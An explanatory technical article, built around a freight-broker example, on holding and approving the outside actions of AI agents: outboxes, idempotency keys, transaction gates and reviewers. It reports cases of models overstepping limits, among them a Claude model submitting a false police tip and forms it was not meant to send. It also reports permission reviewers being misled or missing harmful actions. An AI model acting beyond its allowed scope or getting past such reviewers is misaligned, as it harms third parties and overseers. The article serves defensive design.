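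The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Chen and colleagues built the workflows, set the policy, wrote the adapters and chose risks that Cordon's rules were designed to address. The adapters imitate types of defense, so 14 out of 45 isn't the score of any product on the market. Chen and colleagues also tested each workflow with only one type of defense, whereas a careful operator would use several at once and might stop more.

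All 45 workflows were risky, so a gate that refused everything would have matched Cordon's score. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks, with the same model and settings:

| Benchmark | Agent alone | Agent with Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, customer service tasks | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 100.0% | 100.0% |

They treat the 2.5-point difference as ordinary variation between runs. Cordon evidently didn't stop the agent from finishing normal work, although waiting for approvals lengthened the risky workflows. The experiments used subsets of the benchmarks and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results are good evidence that a joint check can catch harm that separate checks miss, but they don't predict how often it would do so at a freight company or how many legitimate texts it would hold up.

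### When the preview goes out of date

Suppose the agent's trial run finishes at 2:00 and shows that the load needs a replacement truck. At 2:06, a dispatcher reaches the original driver, who will arrive on time after all, and updates the record. At 2:10, the broker approves the plan based on the trial's result. Every check was correct when it ran, but the broker now has two trucks for one load. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* error.

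The risk grows with the delay. If relevant changes arrive independently at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one during a delay *t* is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

If a load's record changes twice an hour on average as pickup approaches, a preview has a 28% chance of being out of date after ten minutes and about a 6% chance after two. This rate of change is invented, but the broker could measure the real one from its own records.

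To handle this, the software records the version number of each entry it reads during the trial. Just before committing, it compares those numbers with the current ones and reruns the trial if any have changed. The last comparison and the change itself have to be a single operation, such as "set this load to 'assigned' only if it is still at version 41". Otherwise the dispatcher's update could arrive between the two.

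The broker could instead lock the load's record for the whole trial, but then the dispatcher couldn't enter the good news at 2:06. Sun and colleagues list outdated observations among the reasons a plan can run without errors and still be wrong. They favor working on snapshots and checking for conflicts before accepting the result, which usually suits freight better because several people may need to update the same load.

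Cordon's own recheck is narrower. Before committing, Cordon lists the staged changes, planned deletions and waiting messages. It copies the changes into the real workspace only if they still match the list, so it commits only what it checked. After a crash, it also checks that the target files are still consistent with the list. But the list can match even when the original truck is already at the dock, so the broker has to add a check for that.

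A change should force a new trial only if it affects the plan, so a new pickup time would but a colleague's note about parking wouldn't. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has developers declare a *footprint* for each tool, which is the data it reads or changes. A program can then work out whether two calls affect each other, and whether the agent read a record before changing it. The broker could use footprints to decide which updates make a preview invalid. The paper's agents also have instructions to read current data before modifying it. But a record read at the start of a long task may be out of date by the end, so the gate should read the data itself.

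Some facts, such as a carrier's price, have no version number to check. The broker has to ask for the price again, or get an offer that is good until a stated time and book before it expires. The user's wishes can also change, which is why *C*ₜ in Cordon's condition refers to a particular time. If the customer cancelled the shipment at 2:08, a plan that was valid at 2:00 is no longer valid.

Even with a recheck one second before booking, the carrier could give its last truck to someone else in that second. When a condition depends on outside facts, putting it in the request is safer. If the broker offers the load at $1,850 and nothing else happens until the carrier accepts, an outdated preview leads to a refusal instead of a bad booking.

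### Test environments with live connections

A test environment is a copy only if it cannot reach real websites or send real messages. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote as if it had seen a person who fit the suspect's description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting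 forms.

The police site marked the tip as spam, and it never went to investigators. According to police dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about it until then.

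Anthropic judged that this and the other cases had "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's assessment is reasonable as far as the known damage goes, but the protection in this case came from the police department's spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control. A hold on outgoing forms would have stopped the tip, and a daily list of submitted forms would probably have revealed it the next morning.

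Search Engine Journal describes two other cases relevant to trial environments. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. If a copy isn't available, the trial should stop, and the real site should be out of reach. In a separate evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. The model misjudged where the commit point was, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent to stop just before it.

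A label or an instruction isn't enough to isolate a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes evaluations in which Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. One of these incidents happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

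The freight broker's copy could leak in a more ordinary way. A copied load record contains the receiver's real phone number, and copied settings may contain a working password for the messaging service. If the agent runs its trial there, the receiver gets a real text about an imaginary truck. Before the first trial, the broker should therefore:

- replace every phone number, email address and bank account in the copy with a test value;
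- remove the real passwords and tokens, and use ones that work only in test systems;
- block outside connections at the network, and confirm before each run that an attempt to reach a real service fails;
- review the log of attempted connections every day, and investigate any that succeeded.

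## Holding outside effects and releasing them safely

No sandbox copy includes the real carrier, bank or receiver, so the outside effects still have to happen even after a perfect trial run. The broker must hold them while someone decides whether to approve them, then send each approved one exactly once.

### The outbox

Business software has a standard way to hold outgoing messages, which Richardson (2025) describes in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*. A program saves each message in its database, in the same transaction as the change that the message reports, and a separate program, the relay, then sends it. If the transaction fails, the message disappears along with the change, so the broker can't text a receiver about a booking that isn't in its own records. If the system crashes after the transaction commits, the message is still in the database and the relay sends it later.

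An ordinary relay sends messages as soon as the database commits. To hold messages, the relay must also skip every entry that the gate hasn't released, so each entry needs a status as well as a destination and contents. Chen and colleagues also store an idempotency key and a link to the earlier results the message is based on.

The relay also has to keep messages in order. Suppose two texts to the same receiver are waiting, one saying 3:00 and a newer one saying 4:00. If the older text goes out last, the receiver ends up with the wrong time. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that compensation alone can't undo this kind of error once the effects have left the system.

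### What the agent gets back while an action waits

When the gate holds an action, "queued" is an accurate reply to the agent. That reply causes no trouble for the text message to the receiver, because no later step uses the result. But the agent needs the carrier's booking number to pay the fuel advance and release the driver, and that number doesn't exist until the carrier gets the booking. If the gate holds the booking for ten minutes, the rest of the order waits ten minutes too.

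The agent could spend that time on another load. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests this skill in a simulated environment where the agent gets a notice that a result isn't ready yet and has to wait or switch to another task. But an agent might read "queued" as "booked", carry on with the same load, and tell the receiver about a truck that nobody has ordered. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests for this mistake by checking whether agents can tell provisional information from evidence that the work is complete.

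The reply should include the outbox entry's number, state that no booking number exists yet, and explain how the final result will arrive. Using different formats for the two kinds of number also helps, because the payment tool can then reject an outbox number in the booking number field.

### Reserve, then confirm or cancel

Some providers avoid the stall by splitting an action into two requests. A *reserve* request sets something aside and returns a real reference number. Later, a *confirm* request makes the action final or a *cancel* request releases the reservation. Programmers call this *try-confirm-cancel*, and card authorization followed by capture works similarly. If the carrier offered it, the agent could reserve a truck at $1,850 and prepare the other three steps with a real booking number, while the broker could still cancel for free.

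Only the provider can offer such an interface. Reservations also expire, so the decision has to come early enough to send the confirm request in time. A reservation is itself a mild outside effect, because the carrier can't sell that truck to anyone else while it is reserved. If an agent reserves ten trucks just to compare prices, carriers may soon stop offering the broker free reservations.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which describes a gate for agents' actions, treats each phase as a separate action with its own decision. The broker would normally require approval for the confirm request, because it can't take that request back. But rejecting the confirm request doesn't cancel the reservation, so the carrier holds the truck until someone sends a cancel request or the reservation expires.

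### How Atomix decides when to commit

Many outside services have no reserve step. Atomix, the transaction system that Mohammadi and colleagues designed for agents, therefore handles each call according to its class. A developer writes an *adapter*, a short piece of code around each tool, that declares the class:

| Class | During the task | Reply to the agent | If the transaction commits | If it aborts |
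|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | The tool runs at once | The real result | The result becomes final | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable, such as writing a local file | The change waits | "Staged" | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email or a money transfer | The call waits at the gate | "Queued" | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

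A carrier booking with a known cancellation fee belongs in the reversible class. The agent gets its booking number immediately, and the broker risks a $150 fee if the booking is cancelled.

The adapter also lists the resources that each call reads or changes, such as a particular load. Every call gets an *epoch*, a number that marks its place in the overall order of work. When no more calls are running, the orchestrator *seals* the transaction to prevent new calls from joining it. If a late call arrives for a sealed transaction, Atomix aborts the whole transaction. Without the seal, calls could be added to a transaction after Atomix had approved it.

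Work that began earlier could still change the same load. For each resource *r*, Atomix therefore keeps a number called the *frontier*. The orchestrator raises it to *e* only after every transaction that touches *r* and has an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted. A sealed transaction *T* may commit only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* ∈ *R*(*T*)

Here *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that *T* reads or changes, and *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch among its calls. The condition holds once no earlier work on any of those resources can still arrive.

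### The freight order in Atomix

Suppose the agent proposes the four steps in the safer order, and Atomix numbers them 21 to 24.

1. The booking (21) runs at once. The carrier accepts and returns a booking number.
2. The payment (22), the driver release (23) and the text (24) wait at the gate. The agent gets three "queued" replies.
3. The orchestrator seals the transaction, whose highest epoch is 24.
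4. Another of the broker's agents is changing the dock appointment for the same load. It began at epoch 19 and hasn't finished, so the load's frontier can't pass 19. Because 19 is less than 24, the freight transaction waits.
5. The other agent finishes, and the orchestrator raises the load's frontier to 24. Atomix now checks whether anything the freight agent read has changed. If the appointment has moved, Atomix aborts the transaction, discards the three waiting actions, cancels the booking and tries again.
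6. If nothing has changed, Atomix runs any extra checks that the operator has added. It then sends the payment, the driver release and the text.

Each abort in step 5 costs the broker $150, so booking trucks immediately could become expensive if its agents often conflict over the same loads. Atomix sends waiting actions in epoch order, so it wouldn't have corrected the agent's original order.

The broker also planned to text the receiver only after the driver confirmed leaving, but in the example the agent wrote the text before anyone had told the driver to go. The broker could move the text into a second transaction that starts once the driver is on the road, but by then the first transaction would be final. Mohammadi and colleagues leave such choices to the developer and suggest grouping the smallest set of effects that must succeed or fail together.

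Atomix depends heavily on the orchestrator. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately raised frontiers too early, all 200 trials committed in the wrong order, and when they never raised them, all 200 got stuck. A frozen agent can therefore block all other work on a load until the orchestrator stops waiting for that agent. The frontier also covers only work that the orchestrator tracks, not a dispatcher's phone call to the original driver.

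Atomix doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 nonsensical transactions, but it committed none of them after the researchers added a check of the contents.

### The test on sends that should have been stopped

Mohammadi and colleagues tested gating with a workflow that sent messages to a real mail and web endpoint. They set up five reasons to stop a send:

- A tool failed.
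- The agent was trying several plans in parallel and chose a different one.
- Data that the agent had read was out of date.
- A final check vetoed the transaction.
- The task timed out.

Each method faced each reason 100 times.

| Method | Sends that got out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix, with the send gated | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
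| Atomix, with the send in the wrong class | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Compensation alone stopped the send only when the final check vetoed it. In the other four cases, the message had already gone and could not be recalled. Checkpoint replay restores the agent's earlier state and runs the steps again, so it sent the message again after a tool failure or a timeout. Checkpoint replay did well on customer service tasks with faults in 30% of the calls, however. It finished 53% of them cleanly and Atomix finished 57%, a difference well within chance, while the other methods finished at most 7%.

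The researchers also ran 500 valid sends for each method, and every method delivered all of them.

Two older methods, try-confirm-cancel and locks with a log, protected the email tool as well as Atomix did once developers had connected them to it. Connecting each tool took about 50 lines of code for try-confirm-cancel and about 30 for locks with a log, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's advantage on this test was therefore that it took less work to connect. That matters because unconnected tools have no protection. In another test, try-confirm-cancel covered only the database, and every email from a rejected plan went out.

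Zero leaks in 500 trials doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each send independently has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰

If the true rate *p* were 0.74%, the chance of a result this low would be about 2.5%, the cutoff for the upper end of the paper's 95% interval. Any rate up to 0.74% is therefore compatible with the result. For a broker that needs to stop 1,000 bad texts a year, about seven could get out at that rate.

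Even the 0.74% assumes that the trials resemble the broker's real cases. In this test, each method either always leaked or never leaked for a given reason, so compensation's 80% means that it leaked for four of the five reasons. A broker's real rate would depend on how often each reason comes up and whether there are others that the test didn't cover. The count also leaves out messages that a provider sent before Atomix had recorded them.

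The 300 leaks caused by a wrong class are the most useful warning for an auditor, because they show that one incorrect line in an adapter can disable the gate for its tool. In a separate test of adapter errors, with 200 trials for each kind, a wrong class let 17 irreversible effects leak. Listing too few resources caused 66 conflicts between agents, while listing too many caused none and only made agents wait for one another more often.

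### Checking the facts again at release

A held action can go out of date, just as a preview can. The gate can compare version numbers again before release, but this also stops actions that are still safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using a test database where a second program made a change just before each action committed. In 1,600 cases where the change was harmless, a version check blocked 80% of the actions, while a check of the actual safety conditions blocked none.

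A condition check on the freight order would test whether the load still needs a truck, the pickup time is unchanged and the carrier's offer still stands.

Neither check let through any action that violated the listed conditions. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the list didn't mention, the condition check let all five through. The broker might therefore use the condition check for routine texts, whose risks are well understood, and the stricter version check for large payments.

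A gate that compares versions should use the version number it recorded itself when the agent read the data. In tests where small language models supplied the number instead, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe changes. The models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen, which occasionally matched the newer record.

For an outside effect, the check and the send can't be a single operation, because the broker's database and the messaging service are separate systems. The gate should check immediately before each send, including a retry an hour later.

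### One key for every attempt

Suppose the gate sends the $400 payment and the connection times out. The bank may never have received the request, it may have paid but its reply was lost, or it may still be processing the payment. Retrying is right if the request never arrived, but otherwise the carrier could get $800. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle this choice, counts a retry as justified only if the available evidence supported it, whether or not the retry worked.

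Looking up the payment first often helps, but not always. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated tasks with faults of this kind. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models usually looked, found the result and stopped, causing a duplicate in 0.5% of those tasks. When the request was still in progress, the lookup found nothing, and they caused a duplicate in 56%. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, because the models received no error as a warning.

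Li also proves that lookups can't solve the problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Until a slow request finishes, every lookup gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request must retry at some point. It will therefore also retry when a slow request hasn't finished by then, and both requests will go through.

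An idempotency key prevents duplicates by letting the provider recognize a retry as a repeat of the first request. When Li gave every simulated tool support for keys, the share of tasks with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key or had changed the key for the retry. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a slow request caused a duplicate.

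The gate should therefore create the key itself when the action enters the outbox, store it in the entry and send it with every attempt. The broker can't rely on the agent to notice a duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the tasks where they had caused one.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents and the current time period. That works if the gate calculates the key once and saves it. If it recalculates the key for each attempt using ten-minute periods, a retry one minute later has a 10% chance of falling into the next period and getting a new key. If the key leaves out the time, the bank may ignore a genuine second advance because it looks the same as the first. A key based on the purpose, such as the load number followed by "fuel advance 1", avoids both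 problems. Khan's own test integrations use such keys.

Providers remember keys for a limited time. Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and it treats any request that reuses a deleted key as new. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, gives the general rule for payment software: the provider has to remember the key for longer than the longest possible gap between two attempts. A long hold doesn't use up this time, because the provider first sees the key at release, but an outage after release does. If the gate crashes on Friday evening just after sending the $400, and someone restarts it on Monday morning, an automatic retry could pay the carrier twice. The gate should refuse to retry a payment that old until a person has checked with the bank.

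Stripe also returns an error if a request reuses a key with different details. If the $400 payment times out and a dispatcher then lowers it to $350, a request with the old key will fail, and one with a new key may send $350 on top of the original $400. The broker has to find out what happened to the first payment before changing the amount.

If a service accepts no keys, the gate shouldn't resend automatically after an unclear result. It can mark the entry "unknown" and ask a person. In Li's tests, when agents had no way to look up the result, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. They caused fewer duplicates in these cases (13%) than with services that offered a lookup but no keys (28% to 31%), because an agent may wrongly conclude from an empty lookup that the first request failed.

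### When one release succeeds and the next fails

The gate has to send the three waiting freight actions one after another. Suppose the bank accepts the $400 for fuel, but the carrier's app goes down before it passes on the driver release. The broker has paid and can't simply take the money back, but the driver hasn't received the signal to leave.

Retries fix this only if the app comes back soon. No gate can prevent one action from succeeding while the other fails, because the bank and the carrier run separate systems, and the first action takes effect before anyone knows whether the second will work. Sending both at once doesn't help, since either can still fail on its own. To ensure that both actions happen or neither does, each provider would have to hold its action first and promise that a later confirm request will succeed. Ordinary email and most web services don't support this.

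Partial release may be fairly common. If each of the three actions has a 2% chance of failing for good, and the gate stops at the first failure, the chance that the payment goes through but a later action fails is

0.98 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 3.9%

That is about one order in 26, though the 2% is invented.

The gate can still limit the damage. In Atomix, it retries a failed action a set number of times, then stops and records which actions went out and which failed. In the freight order, stopping keeps the receiver from getting a text about a truck that hasn't left. Someone at the brokerage can then read the record and phone the driver, so that the driver has both the signal and the money for diesel.

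### Four guarantees

Khan sets out four guarantees that a hold has to give:

1. No held action takes effect before someone decides on it.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. An approved action takes effect at most once.
4. After someone cancels a task, none of its remaining actions take effect.

An action takes effect at its commit point, so an agent may still draft a text or calculate a price during a hold. The fourth guarantee can't cover a payment that the gate has already sent to the bank. When the broker cancels a task, the gate should therefore list everything it has already released.

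In July 2026, Khan reported that common agent frameworks do not meet these guarantees, so a broker should test its own system before relying on a framework's approval or cancel button.

The tests need to replace the bank, the carrier and the messaging service with a stand-in that counts every request it receives, because the gate's own log may be wrong.

| Guarantee | What the tester does | What the stand-in should receive |
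|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the decision | Queues the payment, driver release and text, then lets the agent keep working for an hour | Nothing |
| Rejection is final | Rejects the payment, has the agent submit it again, then sends a late approval | Nothing |
| At most once | Approves the payment, stops the gate just after the request arrives, then restarts it | One payment |
| Nothing after cancellation | Cancels the task while actions are waiting and a tool is still running, then approves the actions | Nothing after the cancellation |
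| None (control) | Approves one ordinary text | One text |

The control shows that the gate still lets ordinary actions through. A gate that never released anything would pass three of the other four tests and fail only the "at most once" test.

In the "at most once" test, the stand-in must keep keys only as long as the real provider does, and the outage must be realistically long. Across 630 payment configurations that Sharma generated for testing, a simulated five-minute outage revealed only 15% of the timing defects, and finding all of them took a 12-hour outage. Testers can avoid waiting that long by shortening every duration by the same factor, as Sharma did, which leaves the comparisons between durations unchanged.

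### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is to make the gate a separate program, outside the agent framework. Each tool asks the gate for permission and acts only if the answer is "release". The framework may still handle a pause or a cancellation badly, but the tool then has no permission to act. For each request, the gate goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the task, it refuses.
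2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds it. Otherwise it releases it.

The gate identifies an action by both its task and its key. If it used only the key, rejecting a payment called "fuel advance 1" for one load could block the advance for another load.

Khan's gate prevented every failure that the earlier tests had found. It also released all 20 legitimate changes that an agent made in a set of customer service tasks. These results apply only to tools that call the gate before acting, so Khan also restricted the tools' network access. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool gets an error instead of acting unchecked.

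Even a small gate can have serious bugs. In an early version of Khan's gate, an agent could resubmit a waiting action marked as not needing approval. The gate released it, and a later approval could release it again. Another bug let a rejection mark an action as rejected after the gate had released it, so the broker's log could show a text as unsent when the receiver had already read it. Both cases belong in the acceptance tests.

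The gate also has to fail safely. Khan's gate can save each release and cancellation to disk before it replies, so it still rejects duplicates after a crash. It doesn't save undecided actions, so the agent has to submit them again. A durable outbox avoids this. If the gate is down, the tools must not act, and the tester should switch it off to check this. Each decision carries a code that only someone with a secret key can produce, so the agent can't approve its own payment unless it can read the key.

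Some held actions never get a decision. Khan adds a timer that rejects them after a deadline, and in the tests even a valid approval had no effect after that. Without the timer, a dispatcher who clears the queue at 6 p.m. could approve a text promising the receiver a truck at 4 p.m.

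## Deciding what must approve a held action

The gate can hold the $400 fuel advance, but something has to decide whether to release it. That could be a fixed rule, a second AI model or a person, and each makes different mistakes.

| Approver | Good at catching | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A payment over the limit, an unknown bank account, a second advance for one load | A permitted action that is wrong for this load |
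| Second model | An action that clearly goes beyond the request | Overreach after a vague request |
| Person | A plan that conflicts with something only that person knows | A rare bad request in a long run of good ones |

### Fixed rules

For the freight order, the broker might allow payments only to bank accounts already on file, with a limit of $500 per advance and one advance per load. The broker might also let the agent text only the phone numbers listed on the load. A program can check these limits exactly, and nothing the agent writes can change the result.

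Besanson tested such rules on a simulated purchasing task. With exact rules, the system carried out no action that broke a hard limit. In further runs with unreliable checks, violations appeared to depend on how often the checks failed rather than on how many chances the agent had to break a rule. However, Besanson took the rules as given. If nobody writes a rule against paying a carrier that has lost its insurance, the gate will approve such payments.

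Rules also depend on accurate labels. A program can enforce "never spend money" only if it can identify which tools spend money. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model label tools from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed.

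### The dispute over model reviewers

Besanson's results suggest a reason to keep models out of the check. If violations depend on the check's errors, a model adds errors of its own. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They add that models used for enforcement don't always give the same answer and are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce permissions deterministically.

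The case for model reviewers is that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and asking a person each time quickly becomes unworkable. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes one such reviewer for its coding agent. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks uncertain cases. A second stage reasons about the actions the first one flags. Adding the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

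OpenAI has a separate agent review any action that would reach outside the coding agent's sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions stop to wait for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. They also warn against treating the reviewer as a security guarantee, because testers found ways to mislead it.

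The most critical results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested Anthropic's reviewer on requests written to leave the target, scope or risk unclear.

| Test | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | – |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Anthropic, 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% |
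| Trębacz and colleagues, synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% | – |
| Trębacz and colleagues, real requests | – | 0.9%, including any correct refusals |
| Ji and colleagues, 160 actions the reviewer saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all 253 actions | 81.0% | – |

These figures are compatible because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Anthropic's 17% is also imprecise. It comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

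The reasons for the misses are more useful to a broker than the miss rates. Anthropic found that its reviewer usually recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. In freight, "get this load moving again" could similarly seem to cover a $400 payment that nobody discussed.

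In Ji and colleagues' test, more than a third of the actions were file edits inside the project, which the system allows automatically without sending them to the reviewer. The freight order's change to "assigned" could bypass review in the same way.

Neither side's evidence supports using a model alone for payments that can't be recovered. But a model can safely refuse actions that a set of fixed rules would allow. If an action has to pass both the rules and the model, a mistaken approval by the model can't override the $500 limit, and a mistaken refusal only delays the action or leads to a question for a person.

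### What a model reviewer needs to see

Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into an approval, and keeps out instructions planted in web pages. But such a reviewer also couldn't tell whether the carrier had accepted the booking.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, show how much the missing facts can matter. The command `make clean && make` deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that isn't named in the command. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox and gives a model a short report of what happened. It then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

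In 102 tasks where a tool concealed something harmful, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless. Giving the reviewer predicted effects instead of observed ones reduced harm but not mistaken blocks.

Nobody can try out a bank payment and then restore the earlier state. For the freight order, the gate can instead show the reviewer facts from its own records, such as the booking number, the carrier's agreed price and whether the bank account matches the one on file. These facts shouldn't come from the agent's summary.

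### How well people review

Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default for many users in August 2026, partly because it caught far more dangerous commands than people did in a comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

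Requiring a person's approval as well as the model's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the model missed.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake. Even so, real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

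*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in real work. Their overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change.

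Sending a doubtful action to a person doesn't guarantee that the person will stop it. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 simulated everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. In one version, a model allowed eight routine actions and sent all seven overreaching ones to the user. Users approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% when people had to approve every action.

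A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Some approvals were probably sensible, since nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

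### What improves a person's decision

Better information helps people decide whether to approve an action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and 12 requests to decide on. Half the requests were harmful. One of these would have sent an approved auditor a file containing invoice details that the user had said not to share.

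| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing those facts, the last step, may also have helped, but the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Organizing them made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people let through 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two screens.

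Even with the worst screen, people rejected 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The tasks and participants differed, but how often harmful requests appeared probably explains much of the gap. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw one in every other decision, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. The rate a dispatcher sees in a day is closer to that in Anthropic's study.

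The broker can test whether reviewers catch errors by occasionally queueing a fake payment that has the wrong account number, with the bank connection disabled, and recording who approves it. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

### Finer classes and the number of prompts

Waghmare and Sufi found that a gate with a more detailed scale of reversibility did not reduce the number of approval prompts. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs without attacks and counted how often different gates would have required approval. A simple rule that separated reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times. Their session-aware gate, which uses the R0 to R4 classes and checks for leaks after the agent reads data, would have required it 1,904 times, and both totals are about 1.57 per run.

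The extra detail did improve coverage in a separate set of attacks. The session-aware gate would have required approval for all 29 harmful actions, compared with 18 for the simple rule. It would have held the additional 11 only because it treats a web page request as a way to leak data. A gate that held only high-severity actions would have needed just 1,087 approvals in the harmless runs, but would have held only nine of the 29 harmful actions.

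If the freight broker moves 200 loads a day and holds all four actions on each, someone has to answer 800 prompts. Showing each load's four actions as one plan reduces the number of prompts to 200. If fixed rules can clear nine out of ten plans, a person has only 20 left to read each day.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of that difference probably comes from users wanting a different approach rather than spotting danger, but the high rejection rate suggests that they read the plans.

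### What an approval has to fix

Suppose a dispatcher approves the $400 advance and the agent then changes the bank account. If the approval covers "the fuel advance for this load", the money can go to the wrong company with a valid approval. An approval therefore has to specify:

- the exact action, including the contents of any message;
- the recipient, identified by account or phone number as well as name;
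- the amount and currency;
- the time at which the approval expires;
- that it covers one action, once.

European payment law already requires part of this. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the EU's payment rules, requires that the payer see the amount and payee and that the authentication code be specific to both. The European Banking Authority notes that the rules don't prescribe a technical method.

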